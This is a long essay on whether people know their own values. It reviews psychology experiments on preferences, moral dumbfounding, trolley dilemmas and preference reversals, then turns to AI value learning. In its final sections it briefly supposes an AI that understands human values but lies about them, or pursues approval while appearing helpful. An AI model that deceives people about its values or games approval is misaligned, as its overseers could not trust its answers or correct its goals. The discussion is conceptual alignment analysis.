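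The study by Eastwick and colleagues is the best evidence in this area that people misjudge what they want, but the errors it found are moderate. They are also about attraction, and people don't always value what attracts them. A man may care more about patience in a partner than about a nice body, and regret that bodies affect him more.

### Do reported values match behaviour?

If people's answers to value questionnaires help predict what they do, then people have at least some idea what they value. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz tested the link in 2003 by comparing people's scores on Schwartz's ten values with how often they did things that express each value. The connection was strong for stimulation and tradition; moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction; and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

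In some of these studies, participants described their own behaviour. This weakens the evidence, because people who like to think of themselves as adventurous may exaggerate both their love of adventure and the number of adventures they have had. Bardi and Schwartz therefore also had partners or peers report on the participants' behaviour. Schwartz had earlier tested real choices in an experiment, reported in 1996, in which Israeli students decided how to divide money between themselves and another student. Those who rated power as important tended to keep more for themselves, and those who rated benevolence as important tended to cooperate.

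Friends and relatives can also judge a person's values directly. In 2014, Henrik Dobewall and colleagues compared Estonians' ratings of their own values with ratings by someone who knew them well, and found clear though imperfect agreement. The agreement doesn't prove that both ratings were right, because friends learn about your values partly from what you say about them. But they also see how you behave, and would have good reason to disagree with your account of yourself if your behaviour regularly contradicted it.

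The weak results for benevolence, achievement, security and conformity don't necessarily mean people are mistaken about these values. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure hides the connection between these values and behaviour. Nearly everyone helps a friend who is moving house, whether they care deeply about helping or only want to avoid seeming selfish. We can't learn much about someone's values from such common behaviour, so in these cases their own report may be better evidence.

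## Do people know what drives their moral judgements?

Muehlhauser and Helm thought that people know as little about their moral values as about their other motives. Their most memorable evidence is the claim, with one study cited for each effect, that moral judgements depend on whether freshly baked bread is nearby, whether the room contains novelty fart spray too faint to notice, and whether people feel clean. These effects have held up badly, but there is better evidence that people judge by moral principles they can't state.

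### Bread, bad smells and clean hands

In the study cited for the bread example, Baron and Thomley (1994) tested whether pleasant fragrances improve people's performance on a task and make them more willing to help. They didn't measure moral judgement, and someone who helps more in a pleasant-smelling room may have the same opinions about right and wrong as before.

Simone Schnall and colleagues (2008) did measure moral judgement. In one of their experiments, people who could smell fart spray condemned acts such as sex between first cousins more harshly than people who couldn't. But the researchers wanted participants to feel disgusted, and used a mild and a strong smell. They didn't test smells that people detect only unconsciously.

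Zhong, Strejcek and Sivanathan (2010) found that people who had cleaned their hands, or imagined being clean, judged issues such as pornography more harshly. In 2008, Schnall and two other colleagues had reported the opposite: cleanliness seemed to make people more lenient. Both results could be right, since feeling clean might make people feel superior in one situation and less disgusted in another. But a theory that can explain either result is hard to test.

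David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan (2014) repeated the two experiments in which cleanliness had made people more lenient. In the first, participants solved a word puzzle containing words about cleanliness. The original effect was large (d = −0.60), but in the replication, with 208 people, it was −0.01. In the second, participants washed their hands after watching a disgusting film. The original effect was −0.85, and in the replication, with 126 people, it was 0.01. The original experiments had only about 40 participants each. The replications can't rule out a very small effect and didn't include Zhong's experiments, but they make it unlikely that cleanliness matters much.

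Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined about 50 studies of disgust and moral judgement in 2015. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that they found an average effect of only 0.11, which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would have about a 53 per cent chance of judging more harshly than a randomly chosen person who wasn't disgusted. An experiment would need about 2,600 people to detect such a small effect reliably.

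Landy and Goodwin found the largest effects for disgusting tastes and smells, so an experiment on taste was a fair test of whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and those who had the bitter drink judged moral offences more harshly. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated this with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals all included zero. In one further analysis, people who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who had water, but not more harshly than those who had the sweet drink.

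Even a large effect of disgust on moral judgements would have been poor evidence of hidden values, because most people would probably want to correct for the influence of a bad smell, as they would for the position of the stockings.

### The brother and sister

Jonathan Haidt, who worked with Schnall on the fart spray experiment, had already studied more directly whether people know why they condemn things. For *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Fredrik Björklund, Haidt and Scott Murphy told 31 American students a story about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who decide to have sex while on holiday in France. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer.

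An interviewer asked each student whether this was all right and then argued against the reasons they gave. The interviewer answered concerns about inbreeding by pointing to the contraception, and concerns about emotional harm by pointing out that there was none. Approval rose from only 20 per cent of the students at first to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, meaning that someone stubbornly keeps a moral judgement and is puzzled to find no reasons for it.

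The students also discussed a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse, and a man who might steal a drug to save his dying wife. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers expected people to reason calmly about the stolen drug but to have strong intuitions about incest and cannibalism that they couldn't explain. As expected, students admitted to being dumbfounded least often about the drug. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that some students were flustered, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and saw no need for a reason.

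These results became famous although the study appeared only as a university report. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, noted that the original study had never gone through peer review and that nobody had directly replicated it. The original study also didn't measure how many students were dumbfounded. Its figure of 68 per cent counts everyone who still disapproved at the end, whether or not they had a reason.

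### Did people believe the story?

If the students doubted that nobody would be hurt, they had a good reason to condemn Julie and Mark. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's claims, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

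Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt's team. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their mind, and 15 agreed at some point with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to answer as though no harm could occur.

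In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, only 14 both believed that the pair had come to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still disapproved. After interviews about their inconsistent answers, only one of the four still disapproved and could not explain why.

This is a strong objection to Haidt's interviews, but it may go too far in the other direction. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people can believe an act is harmful because they have already decided it is wrong. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, add that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it was your reason. For example, a man who turns down a swim because it is too much effort may agree with his friend that the beach will be crowded, even though that wasn't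 why he said no.

They tested this with 110 people, 20 of whom chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". When the researchers excluded everyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or norms, as Royzman's team had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. But this rule also excluded 12 of the 22 people who had said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Those 12 had agreed with a reason for condemning an act that they didn't condemn, so the reason can't have decided their judgement.

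McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded only people who had also given the reason in their own words when explaining their judgement. Of the 52 people left, eight (15 per cent) were dumbfounded. This rule probably misses some real reasons, because people don't always write down everything that influenced them. But Royzman's stricter rule left only 14 people, which is too few to show that dumbfounding never happens. If 15 per cent of people were dumbfounded, a sample of 14 would include none of them about one time in ten.

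Dumbfounding also occurs outside the West, though over different stories. According to the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Just wrong?* that dumbfounding in China was most common when people discussed cannibalism. In India and the Middle East and North Africa, it was most common when people refused to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others.

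The evidence suggests that some people are dumbfounded, but probably only a small minority. It is also unclear why being dumbfounded would mean that they don't know their values. Someone who says that incest is wrong, but can't say why, has still told us what they object to. If they object to it for its own sake, there is no further reason to find. A hedonist asked why pleasure is good would also soon run out of reasons.

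The results may be more relevant to whether people have many values. In Royzman's third study, 42 per cent of students thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if no one is harmed. But about 71 per cent of these students explained their view by appealing to bad consequences for people in general, so many may have cared about the norm only as a means of preventing harm, not as a separate value.

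### Is following rules a form of emotion?

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who argued in 2008 that judging by moral rules is mostly an emotional reaction followed by rationalisation. His theory grew out of two dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the lever but wouldn't push the man.

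Greene argues that the thought of pushing someone to his death triggers a quick emotional reaction, and people then look for a rule that justifies their refusal, such as "never use a person merely as a means". Approving of the push requires slower reasoning about the number of lives saved. He thinks that philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant similarly build theories to justify feelings they already have.

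This is called the dual-process account, because it gives emotion and reasoning different roles. Some of the evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which often weakens emotions such as guilt. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that such patients were unusually willing to approve of sacrifices like pushing the man.

Greene and colleagues also tried to interfere with the slower reasoning. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, describes how participants read dilemmas on a screen while pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared in a stream of digits. If approving a sacrifice takes reasoning, the extra task should make people approve more slowly or less often. The task slowed approvals but not refusals. However, people approved about as often as they did without it, which is a problem for the view that reasoning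 leads them to approve. Some later experiments found fewer approvals when people had to memorise something, but *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes the effect as still under debate.

Two other findings have weakened the theory. Greene's early studies seemed to show that people take longer to approve of a harmful personal act than to reject it. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues showed in 2009 that this difference depended on a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone had quickly rejected the act. In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure, while they also had something else to remember, and then let them think it over. Most of those who ended up approving of the sacrifice had approved of it from the start, so counting lives can evidently be as quick and intuitive as refusing to push.

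Emotion probably does contribute to the refusal, but that isn't enough to support Muehlhauser and Helm's argument. They cite *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) for the claim that rule-based thinking is largely emotional, but the paper describes several systems behind moral judgement, not emotion alone. A person can also feel strongly about a rule and still know what it is. For example, a father who is horrified at the idea of hitting his children isn't confused about his values. Greene's theory would imply that people's values are hidden from them only if the rules they give differ from the rules they follow, and testing that requires knowing which rules they follow.

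### Three principles

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, found a way to do this. They wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in only one respect, so that a consistent difference in people's answers would reveal a principle. They tested three:

- **Action:** causing harm by doing something is worse than causing it by doing nothing.
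- **Intention:** harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm they only foresee as a side effect.
- **Contact:** harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle. Frank pushes the man with his hands, so comparing Frank with Evan tests the contact principle. Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar onto a side track, which also drops a man onto that track. Dennis doesn't need the man to be there, so comparing Dennis with Evan tests the intention principle.

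The researchers asked 332 people online to rate such acts from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed clearly in the direction the principle predicted. In the boxcar stories, for instance, people rated Evan's act 0.7 points lower than Jeff's and 0.5 lower than Dennis's, and Frank's about 1.1 points lower than Evan's.

Participants then saw pairs they had judged in line with a principle and explained why they had rated one act as worse. An explanation counted as adequate if it named any real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. An explanation could fall into more than one of these categories:

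| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an adequate explanation | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that didn't fit their ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

This is the most direct evidence that people judge by moral principles they can't state. Haidt's students could say that they objected to incest, and the interviewer asked them to justify that objection. Cushman and colleagues asked for much less. Participants could explain their ratings of Evan and Dennis just by saying that Evan used the man to stop the boxcar and Dennis didn't. They didn't have to defend the principle, but two thirds of the explanations still failed to identify it or any other adequate one.

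The study also shows that people can know their moral principles to varying degrees. Most could state the action principle. Many could state the contact principle but wouldn't defend it, and one admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. Cushman and colleagues think these people worked out the contact principle only when they looked back at their answers. The same could be true of the action principle, so the 81 per cent who stated it may not have had it in mind while judging.

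Some of the failures may not involve a hidden principle. In an intention pair called "Shark", the average difference was only 0.3 points, and the ratings varied so much that some people must have favoured the other act. Others probably gave ratings that fitted the principle by chance, so they would have had nothing to explain. These chance matches would be more common with weak principles. Cushman and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for the average difference in each pair, and people were still worse at explaining the intention pairs. But the adjustment used only 18 pairs, so chance could account for some of the gap.

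The pattern of judgements seems to be widespread. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers to similar dilemmas from a large online sample. The answers fitted the doctrine of double effect, a philosophical principle much like the intention principle, and varied little with age, sex, education or religion. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that some such patterns appear by early childhood, before children are likely to have learned the principle from philosophy.

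### Are these principles values?

The contact principle is a doubtful example of a value. People who notice they have been following it often reject it, and might say that touching the victim affected their judgement as a distracting noise would. The intention principle is a better example. Philosophers and lawyers have defended it for centuries, and someone who hears it for the first time may recognise it as what they believed all along.

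Cushman and Young (2011) propose instead that all three principles come from the way people think about causes and intentions, even when no moral question is involved. People may see Evan as having caused the man's death more intentionally than Dennis did, and then apply a moral rule they know well, that it is wrong to kill people intentionally. If so, they are unaware of how they decide what counts as intentional, but they know the value they are applying.

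This distinction may not matter much to someone trying to write down human values for a machine. An instruction not to kill intentionally would still give the wrong results if the machine counted different killings as intentional than people do. But the distinction matters a great deal for the claim that people don't know what they value, which the experiments with paired dilemmas can't settle.

Muehlhauser and Helm would therefore have done better to rely on this study than on the ones about smells and cleanliness, but they don't mention it in their discussion of moral psychology. It supports the narrower claim that people often can't state some of the distinctions behind their moral judgements. It doesn't suggest that those distinctions are complicated, because Cushman and colleagues could state each one in a sentence.

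## Can values be read off from what people say and do?

People can be wrong about their values only if they have settled values. Many psychologists think that we often don't, and that we instead form a preference when someone asks us a question, partly in response to how they ask it. This is called a constructed preference. If they are right, better interviews and longer records of behaviour won't always reveal what a person values, because the person may not have settled values on some matters.

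### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Compare two bets:

- The safe bet gives you a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot gives you a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The safe bet earns an average of 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 per play, and the long shot earns 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, so which one you prefer is mostly a matter of taste. But if you owned both, you would presumably ask a higher price for the one you would rather play.

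Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They asked 173 students to choose between safe bets and long shots. About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 per cent of students never made it.

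Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. The safe bet's $4 needs almost no adjustment, but the long shot's $16 should come down by about $12. On average, students asked $3.56 more than the long shots were worth and 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting number, and the chances of winning matter more.

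Their second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, tested this more directly. Students chose the safe bet more often when the long shot had the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), but the size of the losses didn't affect which bet they priced higher. The size of the long shot's prize, compared with the safe bet's, affected which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not which they chose (−0.03). How much a feature of a bet mattered to students thus depended on whether they were choosing between the bets or pricing them.

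Careless mistakes can't easily explain this. Suppose a proportion *p* of the students' true preferences are for the safe bet, and students sometimes make random mistakes in choosing and in pricing. You can then work out *p* × (1 − *p*) from how often each combination of answers occurs. This product is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half. It came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, so no value of *p* fits. If *p* were one half, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but they made up 42.5 and 3.1 per cent of the answers in the first experiment.

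However, pricing mistakes may not be equally likely in both directions. Few people would ask much more than $4 for a bet that can't pay more than $4, but people can easily price the long shot several dollars too high. Collins and James (2015) argue that noisy choices and the way people are asked to respond together explain the reversals.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they say they designed their own "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals still appeared, and paying people according to their answers seemed to make them more common. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, had already found the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas. In some later experiments, repeated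 practice and feedback in a market reduced the reversals.

The effect also occurs outside gambling. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Subjective Value in Multi-Attribute Pricing*, a more recent study, describes people who choose a smaller, sooner reward but put a higher price on a larger, later one. In models fitted separately to each person, a dislike of risk and delay helped explain both prices and choices, but sensitivity to the size of the reward differed between the two. Eye-tracking research suggests that attention is partly responsible, because people look at different features of the options when pricing than when choosing.

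### A student who could not correct himself

In a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 men play the bets for real money, after long instructions and several chances to change their answers. Eleven still made reversals. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, six of the eleven soon changed at least one answer, three changed only after further argument, and two refused.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student. All three times, he had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But he had priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550.

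Lichtenstein showed the student how someone could exploit this. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 401. He would end up with no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could then start again. He saw the problem at once and laughed. But he still didn't want to play the long shot, and he thought it was worth more than 399 points, the highest price that would make him consistent.

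His difficulty suggests that he hadn't just made a slip. The students who did change their answers are harder to interpret. They may have recognised a mistake or given in to an experimenter who was arguing quite insistently by the end.

### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They had reason to answer honestly, because any of their answers might lead to a real purchase. These were the average prices:

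| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but prices rose with the numbers for all six products. The students were much more consistent about how the products compared. Over 95 per cent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

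Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Someone might have a range of $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she is first asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, her range allows either answer. But once she has said yes, she must value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later prices will look orderly even though her first answer could have been no.

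Perhaps the students treated the number as a hint about what the products were worth. To avoid this, the researchers used a high-pitched scream, which has no market price. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people, so everyone knew how unpleasant it was before naming a price. They then asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Finally, they asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of various lengths. The average was 40 cents among people first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents among those first asked about 50 cents.

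Other economists, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), repeated part of this work in *One swallow doesn't make a summer* and warned against relying on surprising first results. They found some anchoring, but about half as much as in the original study or less, according to an economics blogger's summary, *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015). Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied on the blog Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original and that the economists had wrongly called them a failure to replicate. Both sides can be right about the numbers, since a smaller estimate may be consistent with a larger one if neither is precise. It is reasonable to believe that anchors affect prices, but not that they usually triple them.

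Even a large effect on prices would not show that people have no values. The students knew that they wanted a good keyboard more than a trackball, and everyone presumably disliked the scream. But they had no fixed rate for exchanging these things for money. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues suggest, more radically, that people sometimes can't tell whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant. If that were common, even the ranking of good and bad things would be partly arbitrary.

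### Error, conflict or no value yet?

These results have at least three possible interpretations. People might have a settled value and report it with errors. They might have several values that conflict, such as wanting both a likely win and a large one, with each question bringing out a different value. Or they might have no value for the thing until someone asks about it.

If people have a settled value, they should give the same answer however they are asked, once they have enough information, practice and reason to be careful. A study by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), which Ariely and colleagues describe, fits this interpretation. One political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and another would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. The first did better when people judged the candidates separately, but people preferred the second when they compared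 the two side by side. They probably cared about jobs all along but couldn't tell whether 1,000 was a lot until they had another number to compare it with.

If people's values conflict, they should give the same two answers whenever the questions are repeated and be willing to defend both. Lichtenstein's student fits this fairly well. He chose the safe bet every time because he liked a near-certain win, and he thought the long shot's large prize was worth a high price. But he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points, so he may also have been unsure what it was worth. If he misjudged how far to adjust from the prize, that would be an arithmetic error rather than a conflict between values.

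If people have no value for something until someone asks, their answers should depend on things they don't care about, and an arbitrary first answer should keep affecting later ones. Anchoring experiments are the best evidence for this interpretation. Ariely and colleagues found that hearing the sound repeatedly didn't weaken the effect of the first number, although the session lasted only about 25 minutes.

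A longer experiment could separate the three interpretations better. Researchers could give two groups different anchors, let both use a product for several months, and ask repeatedly what it is worth to them. If people have a settled value, the two groups' prices should converge. If the first answer created the value, the prices should stay apart. If people have conflicting values, their answers should vary with the product features that the question emphasises.

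A person can also have settled values on some matters and not on others. The idea of a range of acceptable prices allows for this, since a student who would pay anything from $15 to $60 for a keyboard would still refuse to pay $5,000. People's broad preferences could be quite stable while many of their exact trade-offs are not, and then they would have no complete utility function.

### Tea, coffee and the missing assumption

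When someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other, an observer has to decide which answer, if either, is the mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that no amount of behaviour can settle such questions without further assumptions.

They divide a person into two parts. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much the person wants it. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Suppose that Maya always takes tea when she can have tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

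| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Maya takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Watching Maya take another thousand cups of tea wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict it. Watching her make more complicated decisions wouldn't help either. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour.

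Maya could tell the observer that she likes tea, but talking is also behaviour. A planner that always does the opposite of what she wants would make her praise tea if she loved coffee. To learn anything from what she says, the observer must assume that she usually says what she means.

A machine that accepted the second explanation would give Maya coffee for the rest of her life. Being cautious wouldn't be enough to avoid the risk. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the damage by regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best one available, according to the person's true reward function. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible.

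The natural reply is that the second explanation is needlessly perverse and we should prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Call the true planner *p* and the true reward function *R*. You can turn a program for this pair into a program for its opposite by adding two short instructions. One multiplies every reward by −1, and the other makes the planner multiply the rewards by −1 before using them. The two minus signs cancel:

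(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If the program for the true pair is a million bits long, the program for its opposite might be only a few dozen bits longer. The same conversion works in reverse, so neither program can be much shorter than the other. Favoring short programs therefore doesn't reliably distinguish what Maya wants from what she most wants to avoid.

The third explanation may be simpler than the true one. Any program for a planner and a reward function contains enough information to produce Maya's behaviour, so a program that just lists what she does in each situation, and adds that she wants nothing, can't be much longer than the shortest such program.

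This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single 0 stands for the true planner and reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take only a short program.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these strange ones. It would have to record exactly how far a person falls short of what they want in each situation, including how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so Maya's behaviour alone doesn't determine which explanation people would accept.

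Mindermann and Armstrong cite Muehlhauser and Helm among those who have argued that human values are complex. Their own conjecture concerns the planner and the reward function together, so it does not by itself show that the reward function is complex. A man who wanted only to be rich could have thousands of odd habits that got in his way, and describing them would take a long program even though his goal was simple. Mindermann and Armstrong say that a reward function is usually much shorter than a description of the behaviour it leads to.

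People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what others want or how they pursue it that can't come from observation alone. Fairly weak assumptions would be enough in Maya's case. If we assume that people want some things more than others and usually do better than chance at getting them, only the first explanation in the table remains.

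Smaller mistakes are harder to identify. Many computer scientists assume that people usually pick the better option and otherwise make random errors. A machine that relied on this assumption might conclude that a person who consistently asks too high a price for long shots loves them, when the person is making the same mistake each time. Brain signals would give the machine more evidence than behaviour does, but it would still need to assume which signals represent what the person wants.

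### Can a machine learn what nobody can write down?

A machine might learn the assumptions people share from what they write, since people often describe what others wanted and where they went wrong. This wouldn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong, because anyone who trained a machine this way would be assuming that the writers were mostly right.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models are well on the way to inferring values from what people say and do. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant, even when their instructions were incomplete.

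Barnett was criticising researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky had imagined someone wishing for their mother to get further from the centre of a burning building, only for the wish to come true in a way that harms her. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares had used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett's argument runs roughly as follows:

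1. These researchers thought it would be hard to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. Their main reason was that human values are complex.
3. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers are nearly as good as an ordinary person's.
4. So specifying such a function is easier than the researchers thought.

Barnett doesn't claim that they expected advanced machines to misunderstand people. His point is that others can use GPT-4's judgements. A machine could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or refuse to answer, and its knowledge would then be no help to anyone designing another machine.

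The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. Soares wrote that, with a machine, the hard part was always "making it care". The institute's 2017 research agenda compares this to evolution. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this doesn't make them object to contraception. A machine could similarly understand exactly what its designers wanted and have no desire to do it.

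This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Barnett's argument. He agrees that GPT-4 may not care about human values, and is discussing only whether people can specify what they want a machine to care about. Soares and his colleagues had treated specifying this as a serious problem too, and Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to have such good language skills so early.

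A year later, Barnett restated his main point in terms of language models' behavior. These models usually carry out instructions as the user intended rather than pursuing a badly worded goal to an extreme. This is some evidence about their goals as well as their knowledge. But Mindermann and Armstrong's problem also applies to machines. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is only to earn approval might behave identically as long as helping is the best way to earn approval.

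Even if Barnett is right, GPT-4's success doesn't refute the complexity of value thesis. A large language model consists of many billions of learned numbers, so it is hardly a short description of human values. As Barnett says, the thesis mainly implies that machines need to learn values because programmers can't write them all down. The model's size doesn't show that values are complex either, because the model also has to store grammar, geography and much else.

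### How accurate do a model's judgements need to be?

Barnett relies on general experience with GPT-4 and doesn't measure how closely it agrees with people. In 2025, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may not have the same biases, but the study shows that sensible-sounding answers can differ systematically from people's.

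Agreeing with people on well-known dilemmas wouldn't show that a model understands the values behind their judgements, because it may have read the dilemmas and people's answers during training. A better test would use new and unusual cases in pairs that differ in only one respect, like the pairs Cushman and colleagues used to test their three principles. A model that had learned the principles should change its ratings when people do, and by about as much. Researchers would also need to ask people the same questions in several ways, because if people's answers changed with the wording, the model would have no single correct answer to match.

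How accurate a model's judgements need to be depends on what they are used for. Suppose a model badly overrates one outcome in a million. Someone who asks it for advice about everyday decisions may never notice. But a machine that searched a billion possible outcomes for the one the model rated highest would come across about a thousand of these errors, and it would probably choose one of them because their ratings are too high.

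Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human accuracy, and points out that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal judge. That is a fair reading of the essay. But ordinary people's judgements might fail in the same way if a machine searched a billion outcomes for the one they would rate highest, because people have only had to judge a tiny fraction of the outcomes such a machine could produce.

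## Could a short rule lie behind the many values, or replace them?

Even if people have many final values, one simple process might have produced them all, as a short formula produces the digits of pi. Or people might give up most of their values for a single simple one if they reflected for long enough. Either possibility would threaten the algorithmic form of the complexity of value thesis. Its defenders have to take the first seriously, because their own explanation of why values are complex starts from a simple process.

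### One criterion, many desires

Natural selection favours whatever increases inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives it has helped. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply want to increase it. Nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, and people who learn about it still use contraception.

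In principle, an animal that wanted only fitness could survive without any other drives. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would stop eating sweets once they reduced its chances of reproducing. It would explore its surroundings without being curious if it knew that exploring had helped its ancestors. But it would need to know a great deal about what leads to reproduction, and biologists have worked out much of this only in the last century.

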